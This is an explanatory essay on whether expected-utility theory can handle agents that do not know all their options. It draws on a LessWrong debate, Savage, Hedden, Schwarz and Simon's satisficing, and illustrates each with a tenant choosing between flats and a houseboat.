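# The frictionless-plane objection: can expected-utility models handle an agent that does not know all its options?

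## What does the objection say, and what does expected-utility theory assume?

Expected-utility theory is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and philosophy. According to the theory, an agent should list its options, work out how good each would be on average, and take the one with the highest average. The frictionless-plane objection is that real agents rarely have such a list. Someone looking for a home has not seen every flat in the city, and there may be ways of living she has never thought of. An agent that searches until it finds something acceptable seems not to need a list.

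### The original comment

The objection gets its name from a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. The comment appears under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a 2010 post about why people keep bargains after they have received the benefit. In the post's example, a hitchhiker pays his rescuer once he is safe. Two explanations predict this payment. The hitchhiker may have a utility function (a scale of how much he wants each result) that gives some weight to the rescuer's gain, or he may have a purely selfish one but be unable to decide in certain ways because of how he evolved.

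One critic, whom other participants call pjeby, went further than the post and denied that people maximise utility in any natural sense of the word. According to pjeby, people mostly act to keep the things they monitor, including their own feelings, within a tolerance, which is the range in which something can vary before they respond.

A defender of utility replied that the framework can model any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, so pjeby asked for a utility model of being indecisive. The defender thought this was trivial, because indecision comes with certain behaviour, usually facial expressions, and one can assign that behaviour a high utility in the right conditions. But pjeby meant what people do *because* they are unsure, such as seeking more information, trying another way of ranking, inventing new approaches, or asking whether they have framed the problem properly.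 A sorted list of utilities did not seem to pjeby to show when none of the listed options is acceptable. Therefore, pjeby objected that choosing by utility rests on a "bogus assumption that you know what all the options are".

pjeby compared this assumption to the frictionless plane of physics exercises, and added the spherical cow, the physicists' joke about models that simplify too much. The comparison is a fair one to take seriously. Leaving out friction does no harm when friction is small, and it ruins the answer when the question is why a block stays put on a slope. In the same way, a complete list is a harmless assumption when a waiter has just handed over the menu. It is much less harmless when the question is how anything gets onto the menu.

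As an alternative, pjeby described an agent that works by tolerances. It can satisfice, which means searching for options until it finds one that is good enough. (Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the word, had argued along these lines in the 1950s.) Such an agent doesn't need to know that it has all the options. However, pjeby noted one exception, which is that an agent may have a low tolerance for not knowing all of them and would then act on that ignorance.

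Another participant in the thread answered the question about indecision. Each option's utility has a probability distribution, so the agent can rank options by the mean and use the spread, or standard deviation, to measure how unsure it is. If two options have similar means and wide spreads, collecting information may be worthwhile. This is correct, and it shows that an agent with a utility function can have good reason to hesitate. But it doesn't answer the complaint about the list, because measuring the spread of options already on the list doesn't add new ones.

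### The expected-utility rule

To see where the list comes in, it helps to have the theory's parts laid out. An *option* (or act, or action) is something the agent could do in the situation. A *state* is a full description of everything that matters to the decision and lies outside the agent's control. An option and a state together fix a *consequence*, which is what the agent ends up with. The agent's *probabilities* measure how strongly she believes in each state, and they sum to one. Her *utilities* measure how much she wants each consequence. The expected utility of an option *a* is then the average of the utilities it might yield, weighted by the probabilities of the states *s*:

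EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over all states. The rule is to take the option with the highest EU.

Suppose a tenant rates homes on a scale from 0 to 100 and has seen two flats. The first is worth 40 to her whatever happens. The second is above a bar that has applied for a late licence, and she thinks the council is equally likely to grant or refuse it. The second flat is worth 70 to her if the council refuses and 40 if it agrees, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55. To maximise expected utility, she should take the second flat.

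Her city has two more homes. One is a flat she has not seen, which would be worth 80 to her. The other is a houseboat on the canal, which would be worth 90, but she has never thought of living on a boat. The flat above the bar is worth 25 less to her than the unseen flat and 35 less than the houseboat, but her calculation shows neither loss. It would be the same if the unseen flat were worth 8 and there were no houseboat.

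The obvious repair is to add "look further" to the list of options. The theory allows this, since looking is something the tenant could do, and the formula applies to it as it applies to signing a lease. To use the formula, she has to estimate what she would give up by looking, what she might find, and how probable each find is. She can do this roughly for flats because she knows what flats in her city are like. If looking has the highest expected utility, the rule selects it. But the rule can't add "look further" to the list. If the list contains only the two leases, the rule selects the one worth 55, whether or not she should have kept looking.

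A satisficer in her place would instead reject both flats and keep looking if her aspiration level (the standard an option must meet before she accepts it) were above 55. She would do this without comparing "look further" with anything.

### Savage's acts and small worlds

In one respect, the full theory works with something much larger than the tenant's short list. The statistician Leonard Savage published it in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. According to *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst 2012), earlier versions of expected utility, from Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, relied on objective probabilities like those of dice. Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 showed how to derive a person's own probabilities from the bets she would accept. Savage combined the two approaches. If an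 agent's preferences among acts obey his axioms, she chooses *as if* she had probabilities and utilities and were maximising expected utility.

What matters here is the collection of acts that the agent has to rank. Savage defined an act as a function from states to consequences, in other words a complete specification of what the agent gets in each state. And he required preferences over *all* such functions. His own kitchen example shows how many that is. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states (the egg is good, the egg is rotten), and the three acts lead to six different consequences, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs. Six possible consequences in each of two states make 6 × 6 = 36 functions. The cook can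 perform three of them. Among the other 33 is the act that yields a six-egg omelette with no saucer to wash, even if the sixth egg is rotten. (Savage's theorem in fact needs infinitely many states, so this kitchen is too small for it, but it does show how quickly the impossible acts pile up.)

Savage included acts that nobody can perform so that he could measure an agent's desires and beliefs separately. We can learn how much the cook wants a consequence, apart from his beliefs about eggs, by asking him to rank acts that each bring the same consequence in every state. We can learn what he believes by asking whether he would rather have a prize if the egg is good or the same prize if it is rotten. If he prefers the first, he thinks a good egg is more probable. We can ask both questions even if nobody could deliver the options they describe.

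A theory that covers every function from states to consequences can still leave out the houseboat, because the functions come from a stock of states and consequences that somebody wrote down beforehand. No function leads to "living on a houseboat" unless that consequence is in the stock. Even when it is, many functions lead to it, and after ranking them all the tenant must still know which ones she can carry out before she can choose. Savage takes the available functions as known, and the objection applies at this step. The full collection of functions is far larger than the set of things the tenant can do, yet it may still omit the best of them.

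Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Anyone who fully followed the first would have to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life and choose one today. Savage thought this was ridiculous to ask of people, who can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He therefore intended his theory for *small worlds*, which are limited decision problems described coarsely enough for a person to manage. He admitted that he had no precise criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice was partly a matter of judgement and experience.

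The tenant's small world contains two flats and a licence application, and the rule works as intended within it. Savage's concession means that the rule works only after someone has decided what the small world includes. To that extent, he granted part of the objection more than half a century before pjeby made it.

But Savage's difficulty differed somewhat from the tenant's. He was worried about having too much to think through, and he proposed to leave some of it out on purpose. Chess presents the same difficulty, since a beginner can list White's twenty legal first moves but can't work out where each one leads. The tenant hadn't thought of houseboats at all, so she couldn't have chosen to leave them out, and more computing power applied to the two flats wouldn't have revealed them.

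Svetlova and van Elst write more bluntly that Savage's framework presupposes full knowledge of the possible events, acts and outcomes, so that choosing becomes the mechanical application of a rule. They connect this with what the economist G. L. S. Shackle called an "empty" decision, in which a person knows every possible choice and outcome and only has to work out the answer. "Mechanical" seems a little harsh, because someone who knows all her options may still find it very hard to form probabilities or to say how much she wants a quiet street. But they are right that Savage's theory contains no step at which an agent discovers an act.

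### Three kinds of ignorance

"Not knowing the options" can mean several things, and a reply that deals with one of them may leave the others alone.

To begin with, an agent may not know what an option will bring. The tenant doesn't know whether the bar will get its licence. Expected-utility theory exists to handle this, and most of the economic literature on uncertainty is about harder versions of it. Svetlova and van Elst sort that literature under three names:

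- *Risk*: the agents know the possible events and agree on their probabilities.
- *Ambiguity*: they know the possible events but not the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's experiments of 1961 are the classic case. People knew the colours of the balls in an urn but not how many there were of each, and they tended to prefer bets on urns whose contents they knew.
- *Unawareness*: they know only some of the possible events.

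All of these concern what may happen in the world outside the agent. A tenant could face any of them even with a complete list of homes. For example, she may never have considered that the council might condemn the building above the bar. She would then be unaware of a possible event, but not of any option. So the classification doesn't cover unknown options, even in its most radical category.

Missing outcomes and missing options affect the arithmetic differently. Svetlova and van Elst report a problem that Shackle raised for probability theory. Probabilities over a list of possible outcomes must add up to one, so anyone who adds a sixth outcome to a list of five has to lower the probabilities of the original five, which were therefore wrong. Adding a missing option leaves the existing figures unchanged. If the tenant adds the houseboat to her list, the flats still come out at 40 and 55,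 and only the best option changes. (In practice the two problems may arrive together, because a person who starts thinking about houseboats will probably start thinking about frozen canals too, which adds to her list of events.) Missing options are harder to notice in one way, because every figure the agent has computed can be right while her choice is poor.

The unseen flat involves another sort of ignorance. It is an *unexamined option*, meaning one the agent has not yet found or inspected, but of a kind she knows. The tenant can't say what this particular flat is like, but she knows roughly what flats cost, how they vary, and where people advertise them, so she has something to base probabilities on.

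The houseboat is an *unconceived option*, an option of a kind she has never thought of. She has no attitude to houseboats at all, not even the belief that one is unlikely to suit her. She has no estimate of how good they are or how often they come up for rent, and she wouldn't know to look along the canal.

The border between the last two is not completely sharp, because it depends on how broadly one draws the kinds. A tenant who thinks in terms of "places to live" has, in a weak sense, a category that includes houseboats. But if she has only ever taken the phrase to mean buildings, it doesn't help her find a houseboat or estimate its worth before she finds one, whereas "flats to rent" helps her do both for flats. She might also suspect that she has overlooked some possibilities without being able to name one. This is *awareness of unawareness*, and pjeby's exception for agents who dislike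 not knowing all the options seems to describe something close to it.

The LessWrong comment doesn't distinguish between options the agent hasn't examined and options it hasn't thought of. Hunting for alternatives sounds like visiting more flats, while inventing new approaches, which pjeby had mentioned just before, sounds like thinking of the houseboat. The objection is much stronger if it is about options the tenant hasn't thought of, because the tenant can at least try to estimate the value of another afternoon of viewings.

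### Three claims

It is also unclear what the objection is meant to refute. Participants in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* moved between three subjects, sometimes within a single exchange, and a reply that works for one may be irrelevant to another.

The objection may be a claim about how people decide. pjeby cited experiments showing that people answer the same problem differently when the wording changes, eat more from larger dishes even when they dislike the food, and change what they are willing to pay after seeing an irrelevant number. These findings are evidence against consistent maximising, but they have no particular connection with missing options, since a person with every option in front of her could show all of these effects. Perplexed, who defended utility, thought the theory was probably not too far wrong for really important decisions, because people then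 work extra hard to be rational. Renting a home is presumably important enough to count, but comparing 40 with 55 more carefully won't make a renter think of a houseboat. The extra effort would have to go into searching for or imagining options, which is the part of the process in dispute. Settling the descriptive claim would require evidence about how people come by their options.

It may instead be a claim about how to build a decision-maker. The wording of the comment points this way, since its target is a "cognitive architecture", a design for a thinking system, that picks options by utility. A chess program can work on this plan because the rules of chess supply the moves. Where no rules supply them, the designer has to build something that produces candidates, and the utility function only ranks what that component delivers. A defender can reply that ranking was all the utility function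 was ever for. pjeby anticipated a different move, in which the defender folds all the searching and reconsidering into the utility function itself, and answered that this would solve nothing and only multiply the parts of the theory. The complaint is fair if the aim is to design the system. It has less force if the aim is only to describe the system's choices from outside, and several people in the thread were defending no more than that. (One of them held that the list already contains every action the agent could perform, known to the agent or not.)

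Finally, the objection may be a claim about what rationality requires. Perplexed took this position when pressed, saying that the theory concerns rational decisions, not human ones, and claiming to be more interested in how people ought to decide than in how badly they do it. On this reading, the question is whether the tenant made a mistake, and neither the experiments nor the difficulty of building anything matters. If another viewing would have taken her ten minutes and she never considered it, many people would say she did, though her calculation was faultless. The houseboat is a harder case. She took the best of everything she had in mind, and it seems odd to call her irrational for not choosing something she had never thought of. But the rule was to take the best option, without qualification, and whether she followed it depends on whether the houseboat was one of her options.

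## Do options the agent has never thought of count as options?

The quickest reply to pjeby came from the defender of utility who had offered facial expressions as a model of indecision, in the discussion under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*. The defender argued that utilities attach to every action an agent could perform at a given moment, including those it has never considered. On this view, a person's action is mostly a list of voltages, one for each nerve fibre that drives a muscle. A table of all such lists covers every movement the body can make, so no action can be missing from it.

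The table would be absurdly long. A body with only 100 such fibres, each either on or off, would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) at a single instant. pjeby made a different objection, that people also do things that aren't movements, such as choosing a goal or rethinking how they are choosing. The defender replied that one could give utilities to mental tasks too, which the theory allows just as it allows "look further".

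The table certainly includes the movements that would get the tenant a houseboat. She could leave the letting agent's office, turn left, walk along the canal until she saw a boat with a sign in the window, and ask about it. But she chooses her movements a moment at a time, and the expected utility of each one depends on what she thinks it will lead to. As far as she knows, turning left leads to a walk by the canal, so she will rate it below signing the lease worth 55.

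The defender has completed the list of actions, but the houseboat is now missing from the consequences instead. Someone who knew about the boat could fill in the table correctly and would give the left turn a high number, but the tenant can't choose by that table without knowing about the boat. The unseen flat causes less trouble, because the tenant knows that asking a letting agent tends to lead to flats and can put a rough value on asking.

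### Wrapping an agent in a utility function

The same defender had a more general argument, set out in comments under another LessWrong post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. Its conclusion is that every computable agent, meaning every agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, has a utility function. The construction "wraps" an existing model of the agent:

1. Take a model M that reproduces the agent's behaviour. Given everything the agent has sensed and remembers, M returns what the agent does next.
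2. At each moment, run M and note the action it returns.
3. List all the actions the agent could perform at that moment. Give utility 1 to the action M returned and utility 0 to all the others.
4. Perform the action with the highest utility.

In symbols, if *h* is everything that has happened to the agent so far, the utility of an action *a* is

*u*(*a*, *h*) = 1 if *a* = M(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

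Only M(*h*) scores 1, so the wrapped agent does exactly what the original agent did. The construction works whatever the agent wants and whether or not its choices are consistent.

Another participant objected that utility belongs to outcomes, not actions. A small change to the utility function meets this objection. The new function assigns 1 to any complete history in which the agent did what M would have done at every step, and 0 to every other history. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function will also copy M, so the claim is mathematically correct.

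In the tenant's case, M is whatever process led her to sign the lease on the flat above the bar. The wrapper gives 1 to signing and 0 to taking the other flat, viewing the unseen one or renting the houseboat. All four are on the list, so nobody can object that an option is missing, and she has maximised utility. But the wrapper's numbers don't measure how much she wants anything, so they don't show that she would have liked the houseboat much better. The wrapper would have given 1 to the houseboat and 0 to the flat if she had stumbled on the houseboat and rented it, and 1 to continuing her search if she had rejected both flats and kept looking.

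The wrapper provides an *as-if representation*, which is a utility function that reproduces an agent's choices without describing how the agent makes them. Savage's theorem provides one too, but his axioms exclude some patterns of choice. Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) describes a person they exclude, who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. She starts with one pie of each kind and pays 10 cents to swap the cherry for a second blueberry, 10 cents to swap a blueberry for an apple, and 10 cents to swap an apple for a cherry. She ends with the pies she started with and 30 cents less. No fixed scale of utilities for pies can fit her preferences, because apple would have to score above itself. The wrapper can fit her by assigning a utility of 1 to accepting each trade. The claim that someone maximises expected utility is therefore informative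 only if it is meant in Savage's sense, not the wrapper's.

### What the wrapper can't do

One critic on LessWrong compared the construction to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. The defender replied that if the agent is computable, we can simulate it and work out which action gets the 1 before the agent acts. But then the prediction comes entirely from M. Someone who knows only that the tenant maximises *some* function of this kind cannot predict whether she will sign, keep looking or leave town.

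She also couldn't use the wrapper to decide. Step 3 assigns utilities by looking up what M returned, so she would have to know what she was going to do before she could follow the procedure. Another participant pointed out that one could give a real utility function to a decision-making program to maximise, or use it to compare scenarios that haven't come up. The wrapper replaces the part of the agent that decides, and leaves no such function to give the program.

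pjeby's complaint about folding all the searching and reconsidering into the utility function applies here too. A function that has to contain all of that compresses nothing, in pjeby's view, and is about as informative as the theory that everything is fire. The defender conceded that a giant look-up table could also model any computable agent, but thought that utility functions could be more concise, and that a wrapped model need never be much longer than the shortest model of the same agent. pjeby compared this to praising a new file format because it takes only a few bytes more than the old one to store the same information.

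pjeby is right about the wrapper, since M plus a few extra lines can't be shorter than M. But the defender is right that *some* utility functions are concise. Suppose the tenant's ratings depend only on rent, floor space and distance from work, with one weight for each. Three numbers would then predict her choice between any two flats, including flats that nobody has built yet. A later contributor to LessWrong made the general point that utility theory rules out no behaviour by itself, but that assuming simple beliefs and simple utilities leads to quite different predictions from assuming a simple rule of behaviour. On this view it is the simplicity that gives a utility model its content, and the wrapper does without it.

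But the concise model has its own problem, the one pjeby started with. To predict the tenant's choice, we have to give the model a list of homes as well as her three weights. If the list includes the houseboat, the model predicts that she will rent it, and she doesn't. We could lower the houseboat's utility until the prediction comes out right, but then the model would represent her as disliking houseboats, and it would fail on the day a friend mentions them and she moves onto one. Or we could take the houseboat off the list because she hasn't thought of it. This works, but it means a good utility model of the tenant needs a separate fact about what has occurred to her.

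Economists face this question when they infer preferences from choices. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract on where options come from, gives the example of an economist who concludes from sales figures that readers prefer best-selling books to the ones that don't sell. The economist assumes that every reader chose among all the books compared, but a reader who has never heard of a book hasn't rejected it.

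In a recent exchange on another discussion forum, one participant posted a theorem in support of complete preferences, meaning that for any two options an agent either prefers one or regards them as equally good. A critic who had argued against completeness on the basis of unawareness replied that the theorem shows how we can represent an agent's behaviour, whereas the question was whether people comparing their options should have complete preferences. The poster agreed and shared an explanation, drafted by the AI model Claude, of where the completeness came from. The theorem assumes a choice rule under which at least one option is always acceptable. When both options in a pair are acceptable, the agent is represented as regarding them as equally good, but an agent who found them impossible to compare and picked one arbitrarily would behave in the same way.

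That exchange was about ranking options, and the theorem doesn't cover how an agent comes to consider an option. But the lesson also applies to missing options. We can't tell from a record of the tenant's choices whether she considered the houseboat and preferred the flat or never considered the houseboat at all. The difference matters a great deal if we want to know whether she chose well.

### Options as decisions

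*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that one could in principle build an immensely complicated utility function for a person, and asks instead which model is most useful and least likely to mislead. That is a sensible question about models, but those who defend expected utility as a standard of rationality need to specify the set of options from which the tenant had to choose the best.

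The expected-utility formula doesn't determine what counts as an option. Hedden points out that one can compute an expected utility for any proposition, including the proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition would have a very high expected utility, but there is no sense in which anyone ought now to bring it about. So the theory needs a way to pick out a narrower set of propositions as the agent's options.

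Hedden rejects the obvious proposal that the options are whatever the agent can in fact do, which would include renting the houseboat. In his counterexample, a hiker named Jane comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording it would be best and she is able to, but the water is fast and thigh-deep, and she seriously doubts that she would make it. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for staying out of the water.

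Suppose getting across the creek is worth 10 to Jane, the detour upstream 5, and being swept away −50, and she gives herself an even chance of getting across. "Fording the creek" means getting to the other side, so the probability of being swept away, *given that she fords it*, is zero. Fording therefore has an expected utility of 10 and beats the detour, but only because this calculation leaves out the danger. If we instead evaluate her *deciding* to ford it, we include the danger, and the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, which is worse than the detour.

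Hedden concludes that an account of options must meet three conditions. The agent must be able to do whatever counts as an option for her, she must believe that she can do it, and anyone with exactly the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He supports the last condition by imagining a twin of Jane whose mind is just like hers but who couldn't get across. If both turn back, it would be strange to criticise only one of them.

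Renting the houseboat meets the first condition but fails the second, which requires the agent to believe that she can do it. The tenant has no opinion about renting a houseboat, whereas Jane has doubts about fording the creek, but both lack the required belief.

According to Hedden, only decisions can meet all three conditions, so a person's options are the decisions she is able to make at that moment. This requires that the decisions she can make depend only on what is in her mind. He shows that they do on several accounts of what a person can decide, without choosing one, but the choice matters for the houseboat. On an account he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, you can decide to do something as long as you don't believe that your decision would fail. The tenant has no beliefs about houseboats at all, so, taken literally, the account implies that she can decide to rent one.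 Hedden also considers a stricter account, which requires a belief that the decision would succeed and so would rule the houseboat out. His second condition suggests that he needs something like the stricter account for agents who haven't thought of everything. However, he was writing about people who misjudge their abilities, and his cases don't include options the agent has never thought of.

His third condition is also open to dispute. A demon, like those in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, might watch your brain and strike you down if you are about to make a certain decision. You couldn't make that decision, but a person with the same mind and no demon could. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone in the grip of such a demon. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that because such a demon is always possible, the first and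 third conditions together would leave nobody with any options, and that we should reject the third. If that is right, we can't determine a person's options from her mind alone. This would remove one reason for leaving the houseboat off the tenant's list of options, though it wouldn't show that the houseboat belongs there.

### Options as labels

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks treating options as decisions is nearly right, and his reasons bear more directly on what it means to have thought of an option. He begins with two demands. First, an option should contain nothing the agent is unsure of. Suppose you find a blueberry but suspect it comes from a poisonous tutsan bush. "Eat a blueberry" can't be your option, because its expected utility would not reflect the risk of poison. "Eat this berry" is better. Second, the options should distinguish every act the agent could perform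 from every other. If you can turn left or right, a list that mentions only turning left is faulty.

These demands conflict, because we have to describe the options vaguely to avoid saying anything the agent is unsure of, but in detail to tell all the acts apart. Schwarz takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an experienced marksman aims at a distant target. The marksman controls his hold on the rifle so finely that he in effect chooses among thousands of settings of his joints. "Shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish them. A list of the forces in each joint would, but the marksman couldn't tell you which list he was choosing. Treating his options as decisions instead of acts doesn't help much, since "decide to shoot at the target" is no more specific.

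The marksman shows that people can have options they have never thought of in words. He has never considered any particular setting of his joints, yet Schwarz counts the settings as options because they respond to his goals and information, as when he adjusts for the wind. By contrast, the tenant would be no more likely to move to the houseboat if rents in her city doubled. So the better test of whether an option belongs on an agent's list is probably whether her beliefs and desires can steer her towards it, not whether she has consciously considered it.

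Schwarz solves this by inventing the options. He supposes that whenever an agent makes a choice, it enters some internal control state that produces the behaviour, much as a robot's program sends a command to its motors. Each control state gets a label in the agent's system of probabilities. The label describes nothing, neither a movement ("move left") nor a decision ("decide to move left"), and the agent can be certain of having chosen it without being certain of anything about the outside world. The agent also has probabilities linking labels to results. A robot might think that if it chooses label X, it will move left with probability 0.9 and stay put with probability 0.1. It can revise those figures if it finds itself on a slippery floor. The labels contain no doubtful information, and there are as many of them as there are control states, so they meet both demands.

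Schwarz's model is in effect a more careful version of the all-motor-outputs reply, with commands in place of voltages. It gives a sensible verdict on a case from the start of his paper, in which an agent thinks her options are A and B when they are really A and C, and both B and C would be better than A. Schwarz says that a theory of what is rational from her point of view shouldn't recommend C, since she isn't aware that C is an option. In his model, the command that would produce C has a label. But as long as she doesn't connect the label with C, the command's expected utility won't reflect how good C is, and the theory has no basis for recommending it.

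The tenant's case works the same way. The commands that would take her to the canal all have labels, but none of her probabilities link them to a houseboat. The model allows her to learn such links by trial and error. It has no step that adds "living on a boat" to her stock of results, and Schwarz doesn't claim it has one. He also points out that in practice we always work with simplified lists. For someone at a fork in the path, we write down "left" and "right" and leave out sitting down to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks this is usually harmless because the details we omit rarely change the verdict. In the tenant's case, though, the omitted houseboat is worth 35 more than the flat she takes.

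### The dilemma

If unconceived options count, the tenant broke the rule by taking an option worth 55 when she had one worth 90. Almost everyone who has ever made a choice has broken it too, because there is nearly always a better option they haven't thought of. Telling the tenant she broke the rule wouldn't help her, because she can't follow the advice "Take the best option, including any you haven't thought of." Hedden argues that an agent should at least be in a position to know what a decision rule requires.

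Suppose instead that options the agent has never thought of don't count. Then the tenant chose rationally, but thinking of fewer options makes it easier to be rational. Imagine a neighbour with the same tastes who has thought harder about where to live. She has found the flat the tenant never thought of, worth 80, and has also thought of the houseboat, worth 90. She carelessly signs for the flat. The neighbour has broken the rule and the tenant hasn't, although the neighbour considered more options and ends up with a home worth 25 more. Someone who considers only the first flat she sees, worth 40, can't break the rule at all, because she has no other option to compare it with.

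*Practical Imagination and its Limits*, a philosophical paper on how people come to see something as an option, distinguishes courses of action that are physically open to an agent from those that the agent deliberates about or is psychologically *capable* of deliberating about. Counting everything in the last group as an option would be an intermediate position, since it leaves out whatever the agent is unable to think about. It would still include the houseboat, because the tenant is capable of deliberating about houseboats and could start as soon as somebody mentioned them. She would therefore still have broken the rule.

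*Options as mentalia*, by contrast, puts options entirely in the mind, as mental representations of things the agent might do and takes to be feasible for herself. It argues that people don't only select from what is already out there. A painter deciding what to paint, for example, has to imagine it. This seems a good description of how people choose, and it adds a useful distinction. A person may lack the option of becoming a doctor because she can't imagine it, or because she can imagine it but takes for granted that it isn't for people like her. A tenant could miss the houseboat in either way. But the account is meant to be descriptive. If it is correct, the houseboat wasn't one of the tenant's options, and we can still ask whether it should have been.

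The most natural reply to the dilemma is that it conflates two questions. In Koon's opening example, you see a man in Times Square point a gun at a crowd. He is an actor filming a scene with a prop gun, but you don't know that. In one sense you ought not to shout a warning, because you would ruin the take, but in another sense you ought to, given your evidence. Philosophers call these the objective and the subjective "ought", and Hedden ties praise, blame and rational criticism to the subjective one.

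The same distinction applies to the two women. Renting the houseboat was the best act for both of them. The tenant chose rationally, given what she had in mind, when she signed for the flat above the bar, but her neighbour did not choose rationally when she signed for the unseen flat. A person can choose irrationally and still end up better off, just as a reckless driver can get home first. A defender of expected utility can therefore say that the rule concerns rational choice, that it applies to the options the agent has in mind, and that the houseboat is relevant only to which act was best.

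This reply is good but incomplete. Suppose two tenants both take the flat worth 55. One has just moved from a town with no river or lake and has never seen a houseboat. The other walks past a row of houseboats every morning, some with "to let" signs, but has never connected them with her search. By this reply, the houseboat was the best act and the flat was the rational choice for both tenants. Yet most people would want to say that only the second tenant made some mistake.

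Hedden allows for criticism of an agent that isn't criticism of her choice. He discusses someone who turns down an invitation to write an article because she believes that she would accept and then never write it. Given this belief, declining is rational. We can still criticise her if she had poor evidence for the belief, or if she has it only because she was weak-willed in the past. Neither criticism fits the second tenant very well, because she has no belief about houseboats at all. We could blame her earlier self for not stopping to ask what other kinds of home there are, but then we need to know whether stopping to ask was on her list at the time, which raises the same dilemma about that earlier choice.

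*Practical Imagination and its Limits* argues that an agent's values, goals and consistency can't fully explain why she sees some courses of action as options and not others. The explanation lies mostly in what the paper calls the practical imagination. On this account, the practical imagination has its own norms, and among the most important are those that govern the story a person tells about who she is. The second tenant may think of herself as someone who lives in a building, and so never consider the boats. If there are norms of this kind, she can break them while following the expected-utility rule perfectly. But these norms govern how she makes her list of options, so a defender of the expected-utility rule who relies on them has accepted that a rule for choosing from the list isn't a complete account of deciding well.

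## How does satisficing search choose without a full list?

pjeby's alternative to ranking a complete list was to satisfice. The classic account of this way of choosing is Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which appeared in 1955, a year before he introduced the word "satisficing" in print.

Simon knew of no evidence that, in choices of any real complexity, people do the calculations the standard theory requires, so he looked for less demanding procedures.

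Simon also distinguished everything an agent could objectively do from the smaller set of options she considers, and he pointed out that the rules for maximising could apply to either. The tenant who signed for the flat above the bar maximised over the options she considered, but the full set also included the unseen flat and the houseboat. So Simon's model allowed from the start for options the agent doesn't consider, though he made little use of this until late in the paper. His main concern was to reduce the amount of calculation.

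### Good enough on every count

Simon gave the agent a pay-off function with two values instead of a fine scale of utilities. V(*s*) is 1 if the outcome *s* is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. A man selling his house might treat $15,000 as the lowest price he will accept, so any offer below that scores 0.

One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1, though anyone would prefer $25,000. Simon answered that the seller may never have both offers at once, because buyers come one after another and the seller may have to accept or refuse one offer before hearing the next. If several buyers make offers at once, the seller considers the highest. Simon added that in some cases extra money above the threshold matters so little that two values are a reasonable approximation.

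With only two values, the agent can work backwards from what she wants:

1. Find a group of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. Look for an option whose possible outcomes all belong to that group.

She needs to investigate only the options that look as if they might lead there. Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Sixteen further moves, eight for each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. This greatly reduces the thinking required, but the rules of chess already supply the moves. The method therefore helps more with Savage's difficulty of having too much to think through than with the houseboat.

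The pay-offs don't have to lie on a single scale either. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, the pleasantness of the work and its prestige, and have no common unit for them. Simon let the agent set a separate standard for each goal. If *V*ᵢ(*s*) is how well outcome *s* does on goal *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the level she requires, then an option is satisfactory when

*V*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *k*ᵢ for every goal *i* and every outcome *s* the option might bring.

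Suppose the tenant will pay up to £900 a month and travel up to 30 minutes to work, and she needs to be able to sleep. A £600 flat ten minutes from work but above a noisy nightclub fails because she couldn't sleep there, and a lower rent wouldn't change that. To score that flat with a utility function, she would need a rate at which money makes up for lost sleep, and she may not have one. A drawback of her rule is that it also rejects an otherwise perfect flat at £905.

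Simon's agent examines options in sequence and takes the first that is good enough. In the house sale, the buyers determine the sequence. In chess, Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which a player examines moves, so he couldn't predict which of several winning moves she would play.

### A standard that moves

The standard in these rules is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. If the level never changed, a satisficer might search forever or settle for the first option she saw. Simon proposed what he called a vague principle, that the level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she has trouble finding them.

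One way to make the principle exact is to give the tenant an aspiration level that starts at 70 and falls by 5 after each rejection. She can't go back to a home she has turned down. Four homes come up, worth 40, 55, 62 and 66 to her.

| Order of offers | Level 70 | Level 65 | Level 60 | Level 55 | She ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 55, 62, 66 | rejects 40 | rejects 55 | takes 62 | | 62 |
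| 40, 66, 62, 55 | rejects 40 | takes 66 | | | 66 |
| 66, 62, 55, 40 | rejects 66 | rejects 62 | rejects 55 | rejects 40 | nothing |

The homes, her tastes and her rule are the same in every row. In the last row, the homes get worse so quickly that each one falls short of her standard, even as she lowers it. She ends up with the home worth 66 in 16 of the 24 possible orders, the home worth 62 in six, the home worth 55 in one, and no home in one.

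Someone who could see all four homes together would take the one worth 66 every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a maximiser who had to answer each offer before seeing the next could also miss the best home. Much of the tenant's trouble comes from not being able to go back. If she could, she would return to the home worth 66 in the last row as soon as her level fell to 65. Her rule is also partly arbitrary, since the example gives no reason for starting at 70 or coming down in steps of 5, and other numbers would have left her with a different home.

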